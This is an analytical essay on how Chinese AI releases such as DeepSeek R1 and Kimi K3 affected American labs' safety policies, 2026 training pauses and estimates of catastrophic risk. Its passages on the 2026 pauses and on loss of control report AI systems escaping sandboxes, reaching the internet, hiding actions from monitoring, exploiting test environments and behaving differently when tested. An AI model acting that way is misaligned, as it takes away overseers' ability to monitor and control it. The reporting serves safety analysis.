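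The dates suggest that R1 was at most a small part of the cause. R1 had been out for less than three months when the report appeared, while the comparison with GPT-4 covers two years. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also says reviews have become shorter since GPT-4. The most useful missing number is how long testers had for o1, which OpenAI finished a month before R1. R1 would be a plausible cause if they had months for o1 and days for the next model, but if they already had only days for o1, the cut came before R1.

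OpenAI gave a different explanation for changing how it tests. In its April announcement it said that reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to match this "faster cadence". This is partly justified, because a model that differs little from its predecessor needs fewer new tests, and computers can run many in a day. But some tests can't be hurried. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it was announcing, gives laboratory studies of biological risk and assessments by outside experts as examples of deeper testing. OpenAI also wrote there that it treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users keep finding ways to get more out of it, and a shorter round is likely to miss more.

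OpenAI also chooses how often to release models, and it probably releases them often partly because of its competitors. It almost certainly spent less time testing each model than it once did, and competition is a likely reason. But most of that competition was American, and testing time may have started to fall before R1.

In October 2024, before R1's release, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full risk assessments from three months to six, with an earlier assessment required if a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests.

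### OpenAI's rule about a less careful rival

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" ability could open new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

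If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the April 2025 version lets it lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. OpenAI must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to prove that it is.

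OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards prevent less harm once a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose 100 people want to use AI to plan an attack. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards so that they stop 85% of these people instead of 95%, the number who get help rises from 5 to 15. But if a rival has released an unguarded model that can help 80 of the 100, OpenAI's safeguards matter only for the other 20, and relaxing them raises the total from 81 to 83. The increase is two people instead of ten, which may look too small to be meaningful.

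The example also shows the danger of this reasoning. The total has gone from 5 people to 83, and OpenAI would be relaxing its safeguards just as the world became more dangerous. Several developers could each make a change that seems too small to matter, but together the changes might matter a good deal. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival demands little if the rival has hardly any protection. Much depends on how strictly OpenAI itself judges a "meaningful" increase in risk.

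A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk already present from other companies' models. OpenAI does not list a special announcement as a condition of this routine judgement, so anyone who watches only for a formal change to the safeguards could miss a rival's influence on an ordinary release.

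The clause is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard. It also does not mention China, though R1's release had just shown that a near-frontier model could come from a developer that published its weights. OpenAI would still have to confirm that such a model had High ability, which a strong general model may lack. Kimi K3, for example, was far behind the best American models at turning software flaws into attacks.

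OpenAI also narrowed the Framework in a way that had no obvious connection to rivals. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said these did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle them through other policies. The Framework stayed in use, and OpenAI later wrote in a document about its duties under Californian and European rules that the Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

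### Anthropic's promise to pause while it leads

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February. Some of its promises to delay now depend on its competitors.

These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The first two rows below summarise the promises, and the third describes the case they don't cover.

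| Position of Anthropic's rivals | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it is safe | Delay until its own precautions at least match theirs |
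| A rival that has such a model, or soon will, cannot show that it is safe | No promise to delay |

Anthropic gave no number of months for a significant lead. It attributed the change to a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for, so by its own account the change was not a reaction to damage already done by R1 or any other rival's model.

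A Chinese developer could still affect these promises. In the first case Anthropic's nearest rival is probably American, so a Chinese model a few months behind may make no difference. But the second case requires strong safety evidence from every competitor that will soon have a highly capable model. If all the American companies met that standard and one Chinese developer close behind them did not, Anthropic would no longer be bound to delay. The evidence requirement also matters because Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell which case applies, and it knows least about what developers in China are doing internally.

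Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but said Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected, quoting an earlier description of such policies in which a developer delays "if needed" until its safeguards are ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to read that as meaning only if others delay too.

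*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes another argument for the change. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had become dangerous could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. A softer rule might produce more honest risk assessments. Anthropic also added requirements that make this more likely. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain in it how a comparison with rivals affected its decisions. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

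Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. In April 2026 it reported meeting two of them, including one to launch a set of ambitious research projects. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments.

Anthropic aims for a "race to the top", in which it adopts good practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the more basic objection that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company can set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence by pausing alone than its argument for the new policy suggests. It might still lose revenue and access to the best models for its research, so this point weakens the argument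 but doesn't refute it.

Version 3.0 is a weaker promise than the version it replaced, and a rival's progress now counts as a reason not to pause. It is less clear that Chinese models caused the change. Anthropic refers throughout to other developers in general, and its closest competitors in February 2026 were American. The change can't have been a response to Kimi K3, which came five months later. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect eight days before Moonshot announced K3.

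### Safety practice at DeepSeek and Moonshot

A leader that holds a model back for months gives up more of its lead if the follower hardly waits. DeepSeek had at most a few weeks to test the finished V3 before releasing it. Anthropic had held Claude 3.5 Sonnet back for longer, though it presumably spent only part of that time on safety.

After teaching R1 to reason, DeepSeek added a round of reinforcement learning to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. Mowshowitz noticed that DeepSeek did not train for honesty at this stage, and worried that the omission would cause trouble later. A description of the training doesn't show how well it worked. To measure that, testers would have to give Chinese and American models the same dangerous requests and use the same tricks to get around refusals.

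They would also have to test modified copies. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's or Moonshot's weights can train the model further and weaken its refusals. OpenAI's Framework therefore calls for tests on further-trained versions of any model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. A company that sells access to a private model can add a safeguard after discovering a problem, or withdraw the model. But DeepSeek can't fix copies people have already downloaded, so any testing that might prevent their misuse has to happen before release.

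For now, weaker abilities may partly make up for weaker control. But K3's poor results in cyber tests are reassuring only until its successor does better. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in cyber skills, as UK AISI estimated, an American company that restricts a dangerous cyber ability has roughly that long before people can download a model with the same ability. Defenders can use the time to repair software, but can't assume the restriction will protect them for years.

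### The pauses of 2026

Several developers slowed down after K3, the opposite of what we would expect if a close rival makes developers careless. In August 2026, a month after K3's announcement, Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the leading companies seemed to be "sort of paused". He compared this to the caution period in a motor race, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. He also mentioned a White House plan to examine the most advanced models before their wide release, and a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an industry standards body. Either might lead a company to wait for reasons unrelated to China.

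OpenAI's next pause had a more definite cause. In September, a research model took advantage of a mistake in the company's settings and partly reached the internet, and the company then stopped training its strongest models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it cut the training environment off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to break out of it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later in October, describes how the agents escaped from supposedly secure virtual machines, found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws they found.

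OpenAI's safety margin had therefore been too small before the pause, and the company was partly making up for that. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research also found problems, reporting in October that OpenAI's agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The whole pause took up at most about a month of OpenAI's lead over K3, which was perhaps four to six months.

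Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, when a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the delay is at least six weeks and that Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. He wanted the next model to meet a higher safety standard than Anthropic could yet achieve.

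Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the time lost to the delay. Even so, the delay is better evidence of a larger safety margin than OpenAI's pause is, because Anthropic accepted it before anything had gone wrong with the model in question.

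### Incidents, rivals and calls for a slower pace

The 2026 pauses are evidence against the idea that a strong Chinese release reliably makes American developers less careful, but they don't show that rivals have no effect. OpenAI might have paused for three months if K3 had never appeared, and outsiders can't know whether it would have. The incidents also happened close to K3's release, so the caution they prompted may have hidden pressure from K3 to move faster.

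Developers' statements suggest that competition keeps them from slowing down. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him.

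This combination of worry and reluctance is roughly what Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts at intermediate levels of danger, where firms will slow down together but not alone. An incident can move firms into that range by convincing them that disaster is more likely than they had thought, but the incident alone does not make them slow down.

Companies can also profit from calling for a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits. K3 makes that concern somewhat more plausible, since American developers would benefit from rules that were expensive for a cheap open-weight competitor to follow. A strong rival could therefore lead a company to support regulation without becoming more cautious itself. The best test is whether the company accepts costs before a law requires it to. Anthropic's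 delay partly passes that test, but it came eleven days after a share sale that raised $81.3 billion, so the company could easily afford the delay.

Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed five principles for federal law. They cover risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. He argued that only a law could make every company comply. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Their proposal also supported limits in principle, but it is a much weaker sign of caution than delaying OpenAI's own training would be.

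Mowshowitz reports that Amodei argued the United States had other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A six-week pause would take up about a quarter to a third of a lead of four to six months, so the claim is consistent with most estimates made after K3. A rival can also affect the length of a pause without causing or preventing it, because an incident or a safety concern gives a developer a reason to stop, while its lead affects how long it thinks it can stop for. If K3 had matched the best American models in every respect, Amodei would have found it harder to justify even six weeks.

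Anthropic's decision in January 2027 will be a better test than its statements so far. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security. If a strong Chinese model appears in the meantime and Anthropic starts training with its security work unfinished, competition will be the most likely explanation. If Anthropic waits anyway, that will be some of the best evidence yet that a leading developer can keep its safety margin with a rival a few months behind.

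## From race pressure to the probability of catastrophe

Even if a shorter lead makes developers less careful, R1 may have changed the probability of a catastrophe very little. Estimating the change requires knowing how likely each possible lead is and how likely a catastrophe would be with each one. R1 was strong evidence about the size of the lead but much weaker evidence about how dangerous a given lead is. Estimating that danger means weighing arguments about safety work, misuse and war, which don't all support the same conclusion.

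### Adding up the risk

The total probability of a catastrophe is the average of the risks at each possible lead, weighted by how likely each lead is:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(lead *i*) × P(catastrophe given lead *i*)

To extend the earlier invented example, suppose the observer in autumn 2024 puts the risk of catastrophe at 8% if the American lead is at least 12 months, 10% if it is about six months, and 13% if it is at most three months.

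| Size of the lead | Risk at that lead | Probability before the news | Probability after the release | Probability without a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 12 months | 8% | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| About 6 months | 10% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| At most 3 months | 13% | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| **Total risk** | | **9.8%** | **11.1%** | **9.1%** |

Before the news, the total is 0.4 × 8% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.2 × 13% = 9.8%. The other totals use the same risks with the new probabilities. The observer gave the release a 0.36 chance, so the average of the two possible results is

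0.36 × 11.11% + 0.64 × 9.06% = 4.0% + 5.8% = 9.8%

This equals the starting figure, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

The release more than doubles the probability of the shortest lead but adds only 1.3 percentage points to the total risk. The probability of the longest lead falls by about 29 points. Most of that shifts to the shortest lead, where the risk is five points higher than with the longest lead, and the rest shifts to the six-month lead, where it is two points higher. Even if all 29 points had shifted to the shortest lead, the total risk would have risen by only 0.29 × 5, or about 1.4 points.

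For the release to add five percentage points to the risk, the risk at the shortest lead would have to be about 28%, three and a half times the risk at the longest. So anyone who thinks R1 made the world far more dangerous must also think that a few months of lead greatly reduce the risk, unless R1 was dangerous for some other reason.

Greater surprise makes little difference to this result. The investor in the earlier example had been much more confident of a long lead, and their estimate rises from 8.8% to 9.9%. The increase can also fade. After a year without DeepSeek's next major model, the first observer's estimate falls from 11.1% to 10.3%, reversing more than half of the rise.

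An extra 1.3 percentage points, or about one chance in 76, is still serious when the outcome could be human extinction. But it is small compared with how uncertain the risk was to begin with.

### When a closer rival lowers the estimate

The example assumes that risk rises as the lead shrinks. The race models gave reasons to doubt this. For example, Stafford and colleagues found that a hostile developer may gamble when it is behind and wait when it has caught up. The next table uses the same beliefs about the lead but different risks.

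| How risk depends on the lead | Risk at long, medium and short leads | Before the news | After the release | Without a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises as the lead shrinks | 8%, 10%, 13% | 9.8% | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| Stays the same | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Peaks at a medium lead | 8%, 12%, 9% | 9.8% | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| Falls as the lead shrinks | 13%, 10%, 8% | 10.8% | 9.4% | 11.6% |

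If the size of the lead doesn't affect the risk, even a surprising release leaves the total risk unchanged. If risk falls as the lead shrinks, the same release lowers the total by 1.4 points. Two people can therefore agree about what R1 implied for the American lead but disagree about whether it made the world safer.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all catastrophes as one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm; misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend; and systemic risks, where AI gradually weakens people's control over their societies. According to the paper, a race makes all three worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of an American race with China: being overtaken,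 starting a war, and losing control of AI altogether.

The observer's risks might break down as follows. The split is invented, and it treats the three kinds of catastrophe as mutually exclusive.

| Kind of catastrophe | Risk at long, medium and short leads | Before the news | After the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 4%, 5%, 7% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Misuse | 1%, 2%, 4% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
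| War or domination | 3%, 3%, 2% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| **Total** | 8%, 10%, 13% | 9.8% | 11.1% |

Here the release makes loss of control and misuse more likely, but war or domination slightly less likely. The reasons for choosing these directions vary a good deal in strength.

### Loss of control and the value of a few more months

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI and now warns of its dangers, made the basic case for higher risk after R1 appeared. In VinFuture Prize's interview *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, he said that DeepSeek's rise could intensify competition between the AI superpowers, which might overlook safety as they tried to outpace each other. He didn't estimate how likely this was.

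A longer lead prevents a catastrophe only if several more months of work would be enough to bring powerful AI under control when less time would not. If control turns out to be easy, developers don't need the extra months, and if it takes another ten years of research, a twelve-month lead isn't nearly enough. The observer puts the risk of losing control at 4% with the longest lead and 7% with the shortest, which implies that the extra months would prevent a catastrophe in about 3% of the possibilities. Defending a much larger difference would require evidence that safety problems usually take months to solve, rather than days or decades.

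Rendall and colleagues describe how the most advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A system could therefore pass its tests and behave differently once people were using it. Hurried testing could easily miss this problem, and a developer under pressure may be too quick to accept a good result. But running the same tests for another six months would not solve it, so extra time helps mainly if researchers use it to develop better tests.

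Some people think a Chinese rival adds little to this danger because American companies already push each other as hard as they can. Kimi K3's fall in the rankings supports this view. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third in Artificial Analysis's comparison of models in July but ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. If a leader's closest American competitor is two months behind, learning that Chinese companies are six months behind instead of twelve doesn't change which competitor is closest.

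That is a good reason to think R1 had little effect on safety in early 2025, but it becomes weaker if American companies try to slow down together. A federal law could restrain all of them at once, and the closest competitor still free to speed up would then be Chinese. Amodei wrote in September 2026, in a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The size of the gap with China therefore matters more once an American slowdown is a real possibility, as it was by late 2026.

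But a large lead may not make Americans willing to slow down. Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Several wanted stricter export controls and measures against distillation first, so that the United States could slow down more comfortably later. Qian suspects that time may never come. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in tests, but many people are "still living in the DeepSeek shock" and worry that China has some advantage the tests don't capture. The United States could also widen its lead by developing AI faster, including by having AI systems improve themselves, but that could create the danger the lead was meant to give it time to prevent.

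If Qian is right, the danger depends less on the actual lead than on how threatened Americans feel. R1 could then have raised the risk by frightening people, including those who had little reason to change their estimate of the lead. Qian's argument probably goes too far if it implies that no lead is ever enough, since in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model even though Chinese developers were only months behind. But that delay was for at least six weeks, which is much easier to accept than a year.

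A smaller lead also makes it more likely that a Chinese developer will be the first to build a dangerous system, so that developer's precautions matter. Grey and Segerie reproduce the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, gave companies for how well they had prepared for extreme risks by summer 2025. DeepSeek and Zhipu both received an F, with zero points. Anthropic received the highest grade, a D. The grades are based partly on published strategies and research, so a company that publishes little may be more careful than its grade suggests. Taken at face value, the grades imply that no developer was ready, and that the risk would have been somewhat higher with a Chinese company in first place.

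Catching up might instead make Chinese developers more careful, because they would face the dangers themselves. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans were debating. He said Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", according to Mint's October 2026 opinion column *AI race*.

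But the same column contains evidence that they didn't need to catch up first. According to Frontier Security, an American company, K3 exploited a loophole in the closed environment where testers were examining its cyber skills. DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a paper warning that AI agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". In September, China published a new safety framework that raised the question of whether AI's accelerating progress might escape human control. Chinese developers and officials were already encountering these problems while several months behind, so closing the rest of the gap would have made them little more cautious.

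### Open weights and misuse

A smaller lead could increase misuse because criminals and terrorists would get dangerous abilities sooner after those abilities first appeared. DeepSeek added to this danger by publishing R1's weights, which lets users alter the model's safeguards. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* attributes this to DeepSeek's design, but it applies to any open-weight model from any country. Bengio said that AI systems become easier to misuse as they become cheaper, more powerful and easier to obtain.

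The low cost of turning V3 into R1 makes the problem worse. If adding reasoning to a strong conventional model costs a few hundred thousand dollars, then publishing the conventional model gives many other groups most of what they need to make a reasoning version, and holding back the reasoning model offers little protection.

The risk of misuse depends mainly on whether a model is good enough to help someone do serious harm, regardless of how many better models exist. R1 was poor at hacking, and K3 was well behind the best American models at it, so probably neither release added much risk by itself. The greater concern is that their developers will keep publishing weights as their models improve.

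A shorter lag also gives defenders less time to prepare, and UK AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag in cyber skills had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7. Suppose defenders need nine months to repair the software that a new closed model can attack. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after eight months, criminals can use it for one month before the repairs are finished. If it appears after five and a half months, they have three and a half months, so shortening the lag by less than a third more than triples the dangerous period.

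By the same arithmetic, the danger depends on how fast defenders work. If they need only four months, neither lag leaves them exposed. The trend in the lag is also uncertain. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told NDTV that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and that soon there would be none (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). He was extrapolating from a fall from ten months to four, but ten is the top of UK AISI's earlier range and four is the bottom of its later one.

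Open weights require a change to the risk formula. The first calculation treated the release only as news about the lead, but a release can also cause harm directly. The risk at each lead must then be the risk given both that lead and the release:

P(catastrophe given release) = Σ P(lead *i* given release) × P(catastrophe given lead *i* and release)

Suppose a release adds one percentage point to the risk at every lead, and that 8%, 10% and 13% are the observer's averages before knowing whether a release will happen. At the longest lead, the observer gave a release a one-in-ten chance, so the 8% is a weighted average of 8.9% with a release and 7.9% without one. The same method gives 10.6% and 9.6% for the six-month lead, and 13.2% and 12.2% for the shortest. The total risk is then 11.6% after a release and 8.8% without one, and the average weighted by the probability of a release is still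 9.8%.

The direct harm of one point therefore makes the observer's total after the release only about half a point higher than in the first calculation. The observer already thought someone might publish such a model, so the original estimate included some of the danger.

### The argument that near-parity favours cooperation

Six weeks after R1's release, Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a legal scholar, argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that it would be a mistake for the United States to respond by racing harder, even if China had caught up. Many commentators argued that China had caught up and that the United States must therefore race harder. Goldstein and Salib also doubted that China had caught up, since OpenAI had already announced o3.

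They compare the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the starting line, has good reason to run. If both start at the same point, each would do better to cancel the race, if they can agree to.

Invented values show why. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 50 to a country, losing costs it 100, and a truce is worth 0. With a chance *p* of winning, racing is worth

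50*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

| American chance of winning | Value of racing for the US | Value of racing for China |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 42.5 | −92.5 |
| 80% | 20 | −70 |
| 50% | −25 | −25 |

When the United States is far ahead, it prefers to race and China prefers a truce. A truce appeals to both only when the race is close. But the table also shows a weakness in applying this argument to R1. If a lead of about six months still gives the United States an 80% chance of winning, Americans who want to win will keep racing. R1 narrowed the gap, but perhaps not enough to make both countries prefer a truce.

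Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that the AI race has no finish line and that a bigger lead may bring a bigger reward. Each extra step ahead might be worth more than the last, if better AI helps a country improve its AI faster. They reply that this pattern would be another reason not to race from a tie, because the first steps would be worth the least and the rival can match them.

The reply holds only if small leads are worth little. In the Armstrong model, even the smallest lead decides who wins, so an extra step is worth most when the two sides are level. Goldstein and Salib are probably right about contests for markets and ordinary military strength, where a small lead brings only a small benefit. They are less persuasive about a race to a single breakthrough, which is the kind of race that would most tempt developers to cut back on safety.

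The bigger problem is reaching a truce and keeping it. Goldstein and Salib accept that if neither country can stop the race, both should go as fast as they can. Near-parity without an agreement could then be the worst case. They propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control, and equal shares of the profits as tax revenue. Both countries would get the laboratory's best systems at the same time, so neither would gain a sudden advantage.

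Each side would still suspect the other of racing in secret. Goldstein and Salib answer that the most powerful systems will probably need large, conspicuous facilities, and that the two countries would need to monitor only the very best models. They add that if DeepSeek could match o1 with relatively few chips, someone using the same methods with a huge number of chips could do far better, so the number of chips would still matter. They cite as a precedent the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. They acknowledge those inspections broke down after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This weakens the precedent, because the countries would most need the monitoring when relations were bad.

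Suppose an agreement is possible only at the shortest lead, where it would cut the risk from 13% to 4%. Under the risk formula, R1's release then lowers the total risk only if the chance of an agreement at that lead is above about 60%. By December 2026, the two governments had agreed to hold talks, but not to anything close to a joint laboratory or a verified limit on development. On that record, a 60% chance looks much too high.

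More limited cooperation can also be useful. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that experts told Wired that competition without any cooperation carries cyber risks that could be catastrophic for both countries. Sharing information about attacks is in both sides' interest even if they keep racing. But it would reduce the risk by much less than the nine points in the example, so the chance of achieving it would have to be even higher to outweigh the dangers of a closer race.

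### War and domination

A smaller lead makes it less likely that one country will dominate the other. If American developers are a year ahead when AI begins to improve itself quickly, they might gain an advantage that China could never overcome, but with a lead of three months, China has a better chance of catching up before the United States can use that advantage.

Whether this lowers the probability of catastrophe depends partly on how much harm lasting domination by one country would do, since it counts as a catastrophe here only if the harm is comparable to extinction or the loss of human control. It also depends on how likely domination was before R1. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think spying would make any AI advantage short-lived. Distillation would have a similar effect if the leader released its best models. If those analysts are right, domination was already unlikely,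 and R1 reduced the risk only slightly.

War is harder to predict. States have sometimes attacked a rival because they feared it was about to gain a decisive advantage. A large American lead could make China fear this, so a smaller lead might reduce that fear. But when two countries are close and AI is advancing quickly, either might worry that the other is about to jump ahead. Unlike missiles, AI is also hard to count, so both could believe they would win a war. R1 might have made this mistake slightly less likely by giving everyone a Chinese model to test, but testing it revealed nothing about military systems.

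Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a country would start a war over AI. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to destroy a rival's AI programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons. They consider an attack more likely if one side could see that the other's AI had begun improving itself very quickly. Neither R1 nor any later Chinese release came close to showing such rapid self-improvement.

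They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims. An AI race would add to the tension there, but the main cause of that tension is much older than R1. The chips would also be valuable whether the lead was three months or twelve. So the release seems a poor reason to change an estimate of the risk of war much in either direction. The invented breakdown shows a slight fall in the risk of war or domination, but it could easily have shown a slight rise.

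### Recorded changes in risk estimates

No forecaster, survey or named researcher seems to have published a revised estimate of catastrophic risk and attributed the change to R1 or a later Chinese release. Many people, including Bengio, said that R1 had made the race more dangerous, but they did not estimate by how much.

The best-documented change has other causes. *My P(doom) is 3.38%. Here's Why.* was a 2025 post by a writer who raised the estimate a year later in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. The new figure combines the writer's own calculation of the risk, 42.22%, with a much lower estimate from superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.88% receives 60% of the weight:

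0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The writer's own calculation had been 37.5% the year before. Putting that number into the new formula gives 15.5%, so only about two points of the estimate's 14-point rise came from new evidence, and the rest came from a change of method. The new evidence included systems that had broken rules they appeared to understand, and progress in AI agents. The writer had become slightly more hopeful in one respect, because companies and governments were paying attention to recent incidents. The writer names race dynamics as one reason developers don't stop, but doesn't mention a Chinese release as a reason for changing any of the numbers.

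The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* quotes superforecasters' median estimates from a survey the institute ran in May and June 2026: 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. These were higher than in earlier rounds, but the post gives no reason for the increase. K3 and the July attack on Hugging Face can't explain it, because they came after the survey. R1 and V4 came before the survey, but so did much American progress.

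Public figures' estimates are even less useful for measuring the effect of one release. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20% and that Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase is vague and could cover much more than extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that nobody has a scientific way to determine the odds.

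The lack of recorded changes is therefore only weak evidence that R1 didn't affect the risk. In the invented example, the release raises the risk from 9.8% to 11.1%, but someone who gives estimates in round numbers would probably say "about 10%" both times. The effect should also depend on a person's starting estimate. The increase in the example is about an eighth of the original risk. The same proportional increase would take a superforecaster from 0.88% to about 1%, and would add more than five points to the 42.22% that the post's writer calculated.
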